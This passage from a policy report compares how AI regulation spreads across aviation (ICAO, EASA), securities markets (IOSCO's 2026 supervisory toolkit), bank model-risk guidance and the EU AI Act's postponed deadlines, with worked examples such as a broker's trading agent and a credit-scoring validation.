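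### ICAO considers whether to start

ICAO could set a common minimum for all its member states, but it has not yet decided whether to do so. At its Assembly in Montreal in September and October 2025, several groups of states submitted papers asking it to take the lead. Singapore and Thailand wrote one of them, *Responsible and Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in International Civil Aviation*, with support from Canada, China and South Korea.

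ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 20* (2025) records that other states wanted a strategic vision first and thought a regulatory framework premature. The committee chose not to name any particular technology in the resolution on innovation, so that the text would not become outdated. As a result, none of the 32 resolutions listed in ICAO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Assembly* (2025) has AI in its title. The Assembly did endorse a task force on AI, according to an ICAO release carried by AeroMorning, but it deals with aviation security, the protection of airports and aircraft against attack, and not the certification of aircraft.

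In January 2026 ICAO sent its members a survey on how they govern AI in aviation, and 81 replied. Twenty-nine of the respondents (36%) had a governance framework and three used AI extensively. Of the 19 respondents in Asia and the Pacific, only China reported a comprehensive framework, while Australia and Singapore reported partial ones. The states that replied are probably more interested in AI than those that did not, so the share of all members with a framework is likely to be lower.

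States said they most needed ICAO's help with global principles and AI safety assurance. The results went to a working group on innovation under ICAO's technical commission, with the options of continuing to study the issue or proposing a task force to begin work on high-level documents. Neither option would lead directly to a binding standard. ICAO usually takes two years from proposal to adoption, so a standard proposed in 2027 would be adopted in 2029 at the earliest.

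### EASA in Kuala Lumpur

The gap leaves room for a regional authority to offer its own text. Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, presented the agency's approach in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* at an ICAO workshop for Asia and the Pacific. In September 2026 EASA presented the same approach to the heads of the region's aviation authorities at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur.

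Most of EASA's paper is practical help for an authority that has never assessed an AI system. It includes questions to put to an applicant about the limits of the system's operational domain, how the company chose and labelled its data, and whether the expected human role is realistic when something goes wrong. EASA also suggests that an authority find out where the industry already uses AI, set up an internal group, and hold informal talks with companies before discussing approval. It invites the authorities to note the roadmap, NPA 2025-07 and the new concept paper, and to continue co-operating with EASA, but says it does not want to see one model "copied unchanged".

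An inspector who uses these questions will receive answers organised by EASA's categories, and a manufacturer that has prepared its evidence for EASA will have those answers ready. A foreign text can spread this way without anyone adopting it. In Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's terms, this would be learning if the authority tested the questions against its own cases, and closer to emulation if it used them because EASA is respected. The paper alone is not enough evidence to tell which will happen. No authority in the region appears to have written EASA's framework into its own rules so far.

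The same meeting also received Singapore's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Aviation Safety*, which Malaysia co-sponsored. The paper proposes a regional group in which authorities would share experience, mainly of using AI in their own safety oversight. It describes guidance worldwide as still at an early stage.

Republic of Korea's *Discussion on the Application of National AI Regulations to International Aviation* (2026) examines how national AI laws could overlap on international flights, a problem that EASA's paper touches on only for Europe. South Korea's general AI law classes AI used in the main operation of transport as high-risk, so it may cover airlines and airports, and other countries are passing AI laws too. An airline that uses one AI system on a flight from Seoul to Frankfurt could be subject to two general AI laws as well as two sets of aviation rules. South Korea asks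 ICAO to develop common considerations for when such laws should apply to international flights, which the paper finds ICAO's discussions have largely not addressed so far.

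## Securities markets: IOSCO's toolkit for supervisors

Securities regulators routinely visit brokers and fund managers, go through their records and question their staff. Most of the rules they enforce on these visits, such as the duty to treat clients fairly, do not mention AI but still apply to firms that use it. In May 2026 IOSCO, the harmonisation body for securities regulators, published a set of questions about AI for supervisors to ask on these visits. Using the questions requires no change in the law, so a regulator could start the next day. A regulator could also ignore them, and outsiders might not notice.

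### What members did with the crypto recommendations

IOSCO's board normally starts a project by giving a mandate to a committee or task force of members' staff. The group surveys firms, often publishes a draft for comment, and sends the final text to the board for approval. IOSCO sometimes reviews how members have applied the text, as it did with its recommendations on crypto-assets.

IOSCO published 18 of these recommendations in 2023, for firms that trade crypto-assets or hold them for clients. They set out principles, which each jurisdiction applies as it thinks appropriate. In December 2023 the board approved a plan to monitor progress, and an internal stocktake followed in 2024. A review team then examined how 20 jurisdictions had applied ten of the recommendations and published its findings in October 2025. The table gives the results for nine of the ten (IOSCO, 2025).

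| Subject of the recommendation | Jurisdictions with full requirements in force, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Keeping clients' assets separate | 14 |
| Checking records of clients' assets | 14 |
| Fraud and market abuse | 12 |
| Custody in general | 12 |
| Securing clients' money and assets | 12 |
| Disclosing trading conflicts | 11 |
| Disclosing custody arrangements | 11 |
| Governance and conflicts of interest | 10 |
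| Suitability for retail clients | 8 |

On average, a recommendation was fully in force in 58% of the 20 jurisdictions. The tenth recommendation concerned co-operation between regulators. All 20 had signed IOSCO's general agreement on sharing information, and 19 had further regional or bilateral arrangements, but they had made little use of any of these for crypto-assets. Some reported legal barriers.

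The 58% probably overstates how far the recommendations have spread, because IOSCO chose jurisdictions that had already licensed or registered crypto firms. The figures also do not show that IOSCO's text caused the rules. Some jurisdictions had extended older laws on client assets, and the EU had adopted its crypto regulation in May 2023, before IOSCO finished its text. The review team did not assess whether the rules work. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system, did not assess this in its parallel review either (FSB, 2025).

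Still, in IOSCO's exercise a team from outside each jurisdiction broke the recommendations into key elements and checked them one by one, whereas IMDRF's members rate themselves.

### Six measures in 2021

IOSCO took 29 months to produce its first AI guidance. Its board gave two committees a mandate in April 2019, a draft followed in June 2020, and the final text appeared in September 2021. Singapore had published principles on AI in finance in 2018, about three years before IOSCO's final text.

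The committees found that most firms approved AI through their existing procedures and few saw a need for new controls. Many firms had no compliance staff with enough programming background to challenge a machine learning model. In response, IOSCO's *The use of artificial intelligence and machine learning by market intermediaries* (2021) set out six measures for brokers, other intermediaries and asset managers.

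Under three of the measures, regulators "should require" firms to test algorithms away from the live market and keep monitoring them afterwards, to employ people able to run and question them, and to oversee outside suppliers under a contract that makes clear who is responsible for what. Under the other three, regulators "should consider" what to require on senior managers' responsibility for AI, disclosure to clients and regulators, and controls on the quality and bias of data. The firmer wording is not used consistently, because the explanation of the measure on skills has "should consider requiring" instead.

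The whole text is non-binding, so IOSCO's choice of verb shows how strongly it felt but has no legal effect. Some of the more concrete advice is in the explanations. Firms should, where appropriate, have a kill switch to stop an algorithm at once. They should test it, decide who may use it and have a back-up ready. In critical work, the draft annex for medicine factories excludes models that keep learning. IOSCO did not exclude them but asked firms to monitor them continuously, and noted that some national rules on explaining algorithms would limit their use.

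### What regulators and firms reported in 2024

IOSCO set up an AI working group in 2024, after chatbots based on large language models became widely available. Staff from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) led the group, which included members from 17 other authorities. It surveyed regulators in May and June, and firms and industry associations in September and October. IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (March 2025) reported the results.

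The regulators' survey drew 30 answers, including six from self-regulatory organisations (industry bodies that supervise their own members). Twenty of the 30 (67%) had seen or expected AI in communications with clients, 19 in algorithmic trading, and 18 in automated advice or asset management. Among the 184 industry respondents, by contrast, the most common use was support for internal productivity (30%), while only 8% named algorithmic trading and 7% automated advice.

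Much of the gap arises because regulators and industry respondents answered different questions. A regulator could tick algorithmic trading if a single firm in its market used AI for it, whereas industry respondents answered for their own organisations. IOSCO called the results indicative, but they suggest that in 2024 AI was less common in trading at a typical firm than the regulators' answers imply, and that firms were trying generative AI first on internal work, where mistakes would do clients less harm.

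IOSCO raised a newer concern about AI agents. It warned that one agent's error can pass to others that depend on its output, and that people may find it hard to supervise a system that acts on its own. It made no recommendations at that stage and invited comments until 11 April 2025, at most six weeks after publication, while other bodies usually allow about three months.

### The toolkit's three layers

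IOSCO's board approved the Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets at its annual meeting in May 2026, and IOSCO published it on 25 May. It covers traditional machine learning, generative AI and agents, from development to use, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit's first layer describes areas of risk that a supervisor might consider. Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, named governance, model risk, transparency to investors, risks to markets, cybersecurity and operational resilience in IA talks AI's *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), a podcast from the British fund managers' association.

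The second layer, for use during the visit, contains questions on governance and risk management, outsourcing, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting. It also suggests sources a supervisor can check to see whether a firm's answers match its practice. IOSCO published the toolkit separately as a shorter document so that inspectors could use it on site.

The third layer is a set of indicators for tracking AI across a whole market, such as which firms use it and for what. Another possible indicator is how many pilot projects go into full use. Regulators may lack the means to collect such data. IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes surveys of firms as infrequent and real-time monitoring as limited to a few authorities. Most members that answered IOSCO's survey did not use AI in their own monitoring. IOSCO has set up a forum where members can share supervisory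 technology and perhaps develop some together.

### Questions for a broker with an AI agent

Suppose a broker lets clients type instructions in a chat window. One client writes, "Sell half my bank shares this week, but not if they fall any further." An AI agent built on another company's language model works out what the client wants, chooses when and where to trade, and places the order. The questions below are examples, arranged under the toolkit's four headings.

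On governance, the supervisor would ask who approved the agent, which decisions it may make without a person, and who can stop it. The toolkit distinguishes four levels of human oversight, according to *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, an article by ipushpull, which sells software to trading firms.

| Level | At this broker |
|---|---|
| Human-in-control | Staff read each message and decide; the AI plays no active role |
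| Human-in-the-loop | The agent prepares each order and a person approves it |
| Human-on-the-loop | The agent places orders while a person watches and can step in |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The agent places orders with no real-time review |

ipushpull reports that supervisors are expected to work out the level for themselves instead of accepting the firm's description. Suppose the broker claims that a person approves every order, and its records show 40,000 orders a day and five reviewers working eight hours each. Each reviewer then has 3.6 seconds per order, which is too little time to compare an ambiguous message with the agent's reading of it. The broker is in practice running the agent with a person on the loop at best.

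The supervisor would then ask how the broker chose the supplier of the language model and how it would find out that the model had changed. Nathanail thinks a firm can't pass its responsibility to a supplier any more than a fund manager can pass it to an outside valuer. The broker decides what data the agent sees and how the agent uses them. A contract might let the broker recover its losses, but the supervisor would still hold the broker responsible for the wrong sale.

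To check disclosure, the supervisor might ask whether clients know that software interprets their instructions, and whether they can understand the notice that tells them so. XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) mentions inventories of AI systems, logs of their output, and continuity plans that cover AI failures. With good logs, the supervisor could pick 200 orders and compare the client's words, the agent's interpretation and the trade. The sample might show, for example, that the agent read "any further" as a fall below today's price in one case and below last week's in another.

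If the broker uses the kill switch to stop the agent at noon, some orders will be half finished, and somebody must complete or cancel them. Nathanail's interviewer raised the possibility that firms will lose the staff who know how to do the work without AI. She answered that good records would let a firm understand past decisions after people leave. Those records would help with an investigation, but the broker would still need people who can take over 40,000 orders at noon.

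None of these questions has a pass mark. If the agent misreads one order in a thousand, the broker makes 40 wrong trades a day, and whether that is acceptable depends on national rules about carrying out clients' instructions. The FSB's draft practices of June 2026 are more specific about large transactions. They call for human approval or dual authorisation when an agent's transaction exceeds a set value, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

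### What hardened and what softened after 2021

| Matter | 2021 guidance | 2026 toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Market intermediaries and asset managers | Firms that securities regulators supervise |
| Technology | AI and machine learning | All types, with generative AI and agents named |
| Testing | Regulators "should require" it | Part of the wider areas of risk, with no heading of its own in the second layer |
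| Suppliers | Regulators "should require" oversight and a clear contract | Questions on outsourcing |
| Disclosure to clients | Regulators should consider requiring it | Much the same |
| Records | An audit trail, mentioned in an explanation | A heading of its own, with inventories and output logs |
| Failures | A kill switch with a back-up | Kill switches, and continuity plans for AI outages |

Record-keeping expectations tightened the most. In 2021 a firm could have met the six measures with a general audit trail, but a supervisor using the toolkit would expect a list of every AI system and a log of each system's outputs. This change fits the arrival of generative AI. A generative model can answer the same question differently on different days, so the log becomes the main evidence of what it did on a given day.

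IOSCO's instruction to regulators has softened. Its 2021 measures set out what regulators "should require", while the toolkit offers tools that IOSCO calls "non-binding and non-prescriptive". Testing is not one of the second layer's four headings, though it takes up most of the draft annex for medicine factories. The toolkit builds on the 2021 measures, so regulators can still use both, and the 2021 text remains the better guide to what a firm must do before it deploys a model.

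The audience also changed. In 2021 IOSCO advised regulators on what to demand of firms, and in 2026 it advised inspectors on what to ask them. If national law lets a regulator demand information, a broker must answer an inspector's questions, whatever the status of the document that prompted them.

### Why IOSCO chose a text that commits nobody

Nathanail's reasons for staying with principles were that detailed guidance on particular models would soon be out of date, and that full alignment of rules across countries is unrealistic and probably undesirable. The EU has an AI law that covers all sectors, Britain relies on principles applied by its existing regulators, and the United States was still working out its approach. IOSCO also wanted a text that regulators in emerging markets could use as easily as those in rich ones.

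She saw more demand among members for agreement on definitions, on the names of risks such as hallucination and model drift, and on how supervisors work. A broker can prepare one set of records for the regulators in Toronto, Singapore and Dublin if they ask it similar questions, though it would still have to satisfy three sets of rules.

A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) describes the toolkit as meant to complement national frameworks, not replace them. The toolkit therefore avoids the kind of conflict with existing law that held up ICH's Q12 guideline, since a supervisor can ask about an AI agent's kill switch, for example, under almost any securities law.

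Being non-binding does not seem to have made the toolkit much faster to write. The task force worked on it for two years, compared with 29 months for the 2021 guidance. Non-binding status saves more time after publication, because no member has to transpose the toolkit into domestic rules. The toolkit's broad scope should also help it last, though on the day of publication IOSCO said it was already looking beyond it, at how its work should reflect AI-driven cyberattacks.

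The drawback is that it is hard to tell which supervisors use the toolkit. IOSCO's crypto recommendations were also non-binding, but it could count the jurisdictions that had put them into force because a recommendation, such as keeping clients' assets separate, leads to a published rule. A supervisor who uses a question from the toolkit asks it in a broker's office, and the regulator usually keeps that conversation confidential. IOSCO could ask members whether they use the toolkit, but it would have to rely on what they report.

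### Uptake since 2021 and since May 2026

IOSCO does not appear to have reviewed how members applied the six measures of 2021, and its 2024 survey gives only a rough idea. Of 27 respondents, 15 had given firms some oral or written guidance on AI, six had offered product trials, sample data or a test environment, and none had waived a rule.

Several securities regulators published texts on AI in 2024. In May, the EU's markets authority, ESMA, explained how existing investment rules apply when firms use AI to serve retail clients. Hong Kong's securities regulator issued a circular on generative language models in November. Its headings (senior management's responsibility, model risk, cybersecurity and data, and outside suppliers) overlap heavily with IOSCO's 2021 measures. In December, Canada's securities regulators published guidance on AI across the market, and staff of the US derivatives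 regulator, the CFTC, reminded firms of their existing duties when they use AI.

These four texts came between 32 and 39 months after the 2021 guidance. The guidance may have influenced them, but the arrival of generative AI gave regulators a strong reason to act anyway. All came from jurisdictions whose regulators had staff in IOSCO's AI working group, so ideas could pass in both directions between IOSCO and those regulators. The 2026 toolkit came almost exactly two years after ESMA's statement.

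The SEC did not need a new rule to make AI part of its inspections. Its examination priorities for fiscal year 2025 included checking whether firms' claims about AI were accurate and whether they had adequate policies for supervising its use. It had also brought cases against firms and individuals for false statements about their AI. All of this rested on existing law, and the priorities do not depend on IOSCO's measures.

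Little national follow-up to the toolkit is visible so far. Ireland's central bank, which also regulates securities markets there, told firms about it on 8 June in *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026), which passed on IOSCO's documents without adding expectations of its own. No regulator appears to have announced inspections based on the toolkit by early December 2026. ipushpull expects IOSCO's terms to reach national rulebooks and supervisors' questions within a year or two, but it sells a product organised around the same four levels of oversight and so benefits if firms believe this.

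The toolkit came with a survey on how firms govern AI, disclose its use and keep records. The survey was open until 26 June, or until 6 July according to Nathanail, and IOSCO planned to use the answers in a review of industry practices. IOSCO does not appear to have published any results yet. It has not announced a separate review of its members for the toolkit. If it did so on the timetable it followed for crypto-assets, the first findings would come in 2028.

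## Banks and insurers: how model risk rules spread

Banks used statistical models to decide who gets a loan long before most people called such models AI. In April 2011 two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on how banks should guard against errors in those models. Canada, Japan and Britain later issued similar rules, although no harmonisation body had written a text for them to adopt. In April 2026 the American agencies replaced their guidance and left generative AI out of the new version. The British and Canadian rules are broad enough to cover it.

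### A credit-scoring model under the 2011 guidance

The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, covers methods that apply statistical, economic or similar theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Model risk is the potential for harm when a bank bases decisions on model outputs that are wrong or misused. A sound model can therefore still be risky, for instance if a bank builds it with data on salaried borrowers and then applies it to the self-employed. The guidance's main demands of banks are sound development, independent validation and strong governance.

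A bank might want to estimate how likely each applicant for a personal loan is to default within two years. Its developers would write down that purpose, then document the theory, the data and their limits. One limit is that the bank has no repayment records for applicants it turned away. Under the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the bank should track such gaps so that the staff who use the scores know about them. The developers would also try extreme inputs to find out where the model stops working.

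People who did not build the model and have no stake in the result then validate it. The regulators ask for "effective challenge", which depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus rises with loan volume, and has no influence if the head of lending can ignore them.

The validators examine the model's design, monitor it in use and compare its forecasts with what happened. The invented figures below show why that comparison needs more than one test.

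| Risk band | Borrowers | Forecast defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 55 (1.1%) |
| Medium | 3,000 | 120 (4%) | 126 (4.2%) |
| High | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 300 (15%) |

The model ranks the three groups correctly, so it would pass a ranking test, but it badly underestimates defaults in the riskiest group. If each default costs the bank $5,000, the 100 extra defaults cost it $500,000 that it had not allowed for in its interest rates. The regulators let the bank set its own limits for such errors, but expect it to adjust or rebuild a model that consistently exceeds them.

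Loan officers who overrule the model provide more evidence. Suppose they approve 400 applicants whom the model gave a 12% chance of default, and only 12 default instead of the expected 48. The officers evidently have information that the model doesn't use. The OCC says that when overrides consistently improve on a model, that is often a sign the model needs revision.

The third demand is governance. The board and senior management set the policy, internal auditors check that staff follow it, and the bank keeps an inventory of its models. The bank should review each model at least once a year, and models that it buys need validation too.

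### The American replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC had adopted in 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts and the idea of effective challenge but is less demanding for banks.

| Matter | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
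| Models | Quantitative methods | Complex quantitative methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules excluded |
| Review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Described as common practice |
| Departing from the text | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | Brings no supervisory criticism |

The last row matters most for enforcement. Examiners can still act if poor model control leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice, but they cannot act solely because a bank failed to follow the guidance.

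The 2026 guidance covers other machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that scores loan applicants with a neural network could validate it under the guidance, which accepts that measures of interpretability, or comparison with other models, may be more practical than checking the underlying theory. If the same bank uses a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements for a loan officer, the guidance does not apply to that model, and the bank has to decide on suitable controls under its general risk management. The agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), and planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

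American examiners soon began looking at generative AI. By June they were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. In September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for its members' examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, which Newsroom America described as a resource for them and not a new set of expectations for banks.

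The OCC (2026) uses the government's new term "super intelligence" for AI, and aims the framework mainly at the generative systems and agents that the April guidance leaves out. Its 16 components include testing, human oversight, suppliers and recovery from failure. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of a mistake, so a simple agent that can start payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. In practice, the loan officer's language model is back under supervision, but the bank has to infer what is acceptable from the questions examiners may ask. Brokers are in much the same position under IOSCO's toolkit.

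Some critics of the agencies' approach want firmer rules. In September a group of state attorneys general warned Congress about AI's threat to the financial system and wanted it to move in the opposite direction from the agencies on AI agents (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

### What other countries copied and added

Other regulators have written their own versions at very different times. The table includes the European Central Bank's guide for comparison, but that guide has a different legal origin.

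| Jurisdiction | Final text | In effect | Who it covers | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | April 2011, replaced April 2026 | On issue | Mainly large banks since 2026 | Excluded |
| Britain | May 2023 | May 2024 | Banks with approval to use their own capital models | Within the broad definition |
| Euro area | Revised July 2025 | On issue | Banks using their own capital models | Not the focus; has a section on machine learning |
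| Canada | September 2025 | May 2027 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Included |
| Singapore | October 2026 | October 2027 and October 2028 | All financial institutions | Included |

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), issued the first version of its model risk guideline, E-23, in 2017. That version applied to deposit-taking institutions and, as the law firm DWW notes, covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, as the American definition does. The new version, OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), still divides a model into input, processing and result components, which closely matches a passage in the 2011 American text. But it now covers anything that "processes input data to generate results", which would include a language model that writes summaries.

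OSFI also added requirements that American regulators had no reason to include in 2011. It expects institutions to decide how explainable each model needs to be, look for bias in its data, and prepare for models that adjust their own parameters. When firms asked how they could approve changes to a model that updates continuously, OSFI told them to set their own criteria for when it has materially changed. Firms also asked OSFI to exempt low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents, from the stricter requirements. OSFI replied in its covering letter, *Guideline E-23*, that firms can take the low risk into account when they rate a model, but that the principles do not vary with the type of algorithm.

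In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, consulted on its principles in 2022. Several respondents noted that its definition of a model was wider than the American one, because it included qualitative outputs, and asked the PRA to clarify its intention. The PRA replied in *PS6/23* (2023) that it wanted to include systems that recommend products to customers, and that other regulators had already widened the definition. It cited Japan's principles of November 2021 as an example, so the American text reached Britain partly in a form that Japan had already altered.

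The PRA also asked whether its principles were enough for AI, and the eleven firms and groups that replied broadly agreed that they were. They noted that AI models can be hard to explain and may recalibrate often. The PRA wants banks to watch for many small recalibrations that add up to a large untested change, as the FDA does with updates to medical devices. The British text, SS1/23, remains the main one for AI models. In October 2025 the PRA discussed with 21 firms how to apply it to AI (PRA, 2025). In a 2026 letter to the Chancellor, Breeden and Woods of the Bank of England reported that most participants in separate AI roundtables did not yet see a need for detailed AI rules.

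Singapore wrote a text specifically for AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on it from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), and issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all types of AI, with controls in proportion to risk, as reported in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The rules on oversight take effect a year before those on controls over a model's life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The American text also covers accountability and life-cycle control, but these ideas are too common to show that Singapore borrowed from it.

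The European Central Bank's guide covers only the models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. It interprets EU capital law, which already requires independent validation. Machine learning that a bank uses only to approve loans falls under other rules, such as the EU's AI Act, which treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

### Learning, with some help from banks

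Learning fits the British case best. The PRA compared its definition with the American one, considered what had changed since 2011 and deliberately departed from the American definition. Competition fits poorly, since Britain and Canada both widened the rules, and Canada kept its broad definition after firms asked for a narrower one. Nothing suggests that the United States pressed anyone to copy its rules. Canada's first version may also have come partly from emulation, but the similarity between the texts isn't enough to tell.

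International banks also carried the rules across borders. The American guidance applied to foreign banks' federal branches in the United States, so a bank from Toronto or Tokyo with such a branch had a reason to build its controls around the guidance. The PRA expects British banks to apply its principles throughout the group, including overseas subsidiaries. A British bank's subsidiary in Singapore therefore has to meet the PRA's expectations as well as Singapore's.

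The rules also spread partly through an international text, the Basel Committee's capital standards. Since a 1996 amendment on market risk, these standards have let banks use their own models to calculate some of their required capital, if the models meet conditions that include validation. Basel II extended this to credit and operational risk in 2004. The OCC named American capital rules based on the Basel framework as one reason for banks' growing use of models, and Britain limited its principles to banks with permission to use such capital models. Because of the Basel standards, supervisors in many countries had staff who knew how to assess a model, which probably made the American guidance easier to adopt.

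Canada issued its first model risk guideline six years after the American one, Japan issued its principles after ten years, and Britain issued its own after twelve. These intervals cover only countries that copied the guidance, so they understate how long a rule takes to spread this way. By comparison, IMDRF's risk grid for medical software appeared in EU guidance after five years.

Because there was no common text, the United States could withdraw on its own from the process it had started. The American agencies withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The day before, the PRA had begun to expect banks with approved capital models to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 too, according to the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026). Britain and Canada now expect more of large banks' models than the United States does, though both built on its guidance. A bank that operates in all three countries may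 find it simplest to apply the Canadian version everywhere.

### Basel III as a comparison

Basel III shows how long formal harmonisation takes in banking, even with fixed dates and close monitoring. The Basel Committee agreed the first part in 2010, after the financial crisis, and completed the package in December 2017. Members were to apply the 2017 rules from January 2022, but the committee postponed this to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

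Part of the package limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. Suppose the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for risk) at $100 billion, while its own models put them at $60 billion. Once fully phased in, the rule requires the bank to use at least 72.5% of the standard figure, or $72.5 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the bank needs $5.8 billion in capital instead of $4.8 billion.

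Governments hesitated to move before their rivals because so much money was involved. Australia applied the main rules in January 2023, China in January 2024, and Japan, for its international banks, in March 2024. The EU followed in January 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risk. Britain is due to apply the rules in January 2027. The United States proposed its version in July 2023, began rewriting it after strong opposition from banks, and had no final rule at the start of 2026. Canada introduced the rules in 2023 but in 2025 suspended further increases in the limit on models.

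The Basel Committee publishes each member's progress and sends teams to compare domestic rules with its standards. In 2014 one team rated the EU's version of the earlier Basel III capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. By 2026, three or more years after the target date, most members had most of the 2017 package in force, but Britain and the United States did not. There is no comparable record for model risk guidance, so nobody can say how many countries follow something like SR 11-7. Competition over capital slowed Basel III, but a rule on validating models costs banks far less.

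### Did the international bodies lead on AI?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a report on AI and machine learning in finance in November 2017, before most national supervisors had written anything on the subject. The report warned that financial firms might come to depend on the same few suppliers and on models nobody could interpret. The FSB's November 2024 report added generative AI and repeated the concern about suppliers, and its October 2025 report discussed how authorities could monitor AI's spread. None of these reports explained how a bank should validate a model.

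The Basel Committee has done less, and does not appear to have issued a standard on AI. Its March 2022 newsletter described supervisors' discussions about explaining AI models, governing them and relying on outside suppliers. Singapore had published its first AI principles in 2018 and Japan its model risk principles in 2021, so the newsletter mostly recorded concerns that national supervisors already had. The committee's May 2024 report covered AI as part of the digitalisation of finance. Neither document set new requirements.

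For insurers, the IAIS consulted on an application paper on supervising AI in November 2024 and published the final version in July 2025. The paper adds no new principles but explains how to apply the association's existing core principles to governance, robustness, transparency, and fairness to customers. An insurer that sets premiums with a model, for example, would need to be able to explain the price and handle a complaint about it. OSFI had proposed extending its model risk guideline to insurers a year before the IAIS consultation. American state insurance regulators had agreed on a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states adopted it within two years.

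The IAIS paper summarised what the more active supervisors were already doing. It may matter more to the many members with no guideline of their own, since an insurance supervisor in a small country can apply it without first writing one.

For AI agents, international guidance may start to come before national rules. The FSB's draft practices of June 2026, which include human approval for large transactions, came five months before the OCC's framework for examiners. Singapore plans to wait until 2027 to consult the industry on what further guidance it needs for agents, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were doing more to contain AI risks. If the FSB finishes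 its practices before Singapore and others draft their own, those supervisors will have an international text on agents to start from, which earlier supervisors did not have for credit-scoring models.

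## The EU AI Act: a horizontal law and the sectors it covers

Regulators of medicines, medical devices, aviation and banks add AI to the rules they already enforce in their own industries. In April 2021 the European Commission instead proposed a single law for AI across almost all industries. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Unless the EU moves the date again, makers of AI medical devices will first face these duties more than seven years after the proposal.

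### The old dates and the new ones

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in 2026, changed only some of its dates. The new dates below come from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, and from a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

| Duty | Date in the 2024 Act | Date since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
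| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking synthetic content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
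| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the member states in the Council failed to agree on 28 April 2026 but reached a deal on 6 May, according to MedTech Europe (2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council had given its final approval by 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The old dates remained law until then, as the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed out in the spring, so careful companies had to prepare for a deadline they expected to change.

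The delay also exempts more systems from the high-risk rules. Under the amended Act, a stand-alone system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet them only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that launches an AI hiring tool in November 2027 and changes little could sell it for years without complying, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

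### Late standards

According to the European Parliament's summary, the official reason for the delay was to make sure the necessary standards and support measures were in place. The Act needs standards because its requirements are broad. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act does not specify how a company would show this.

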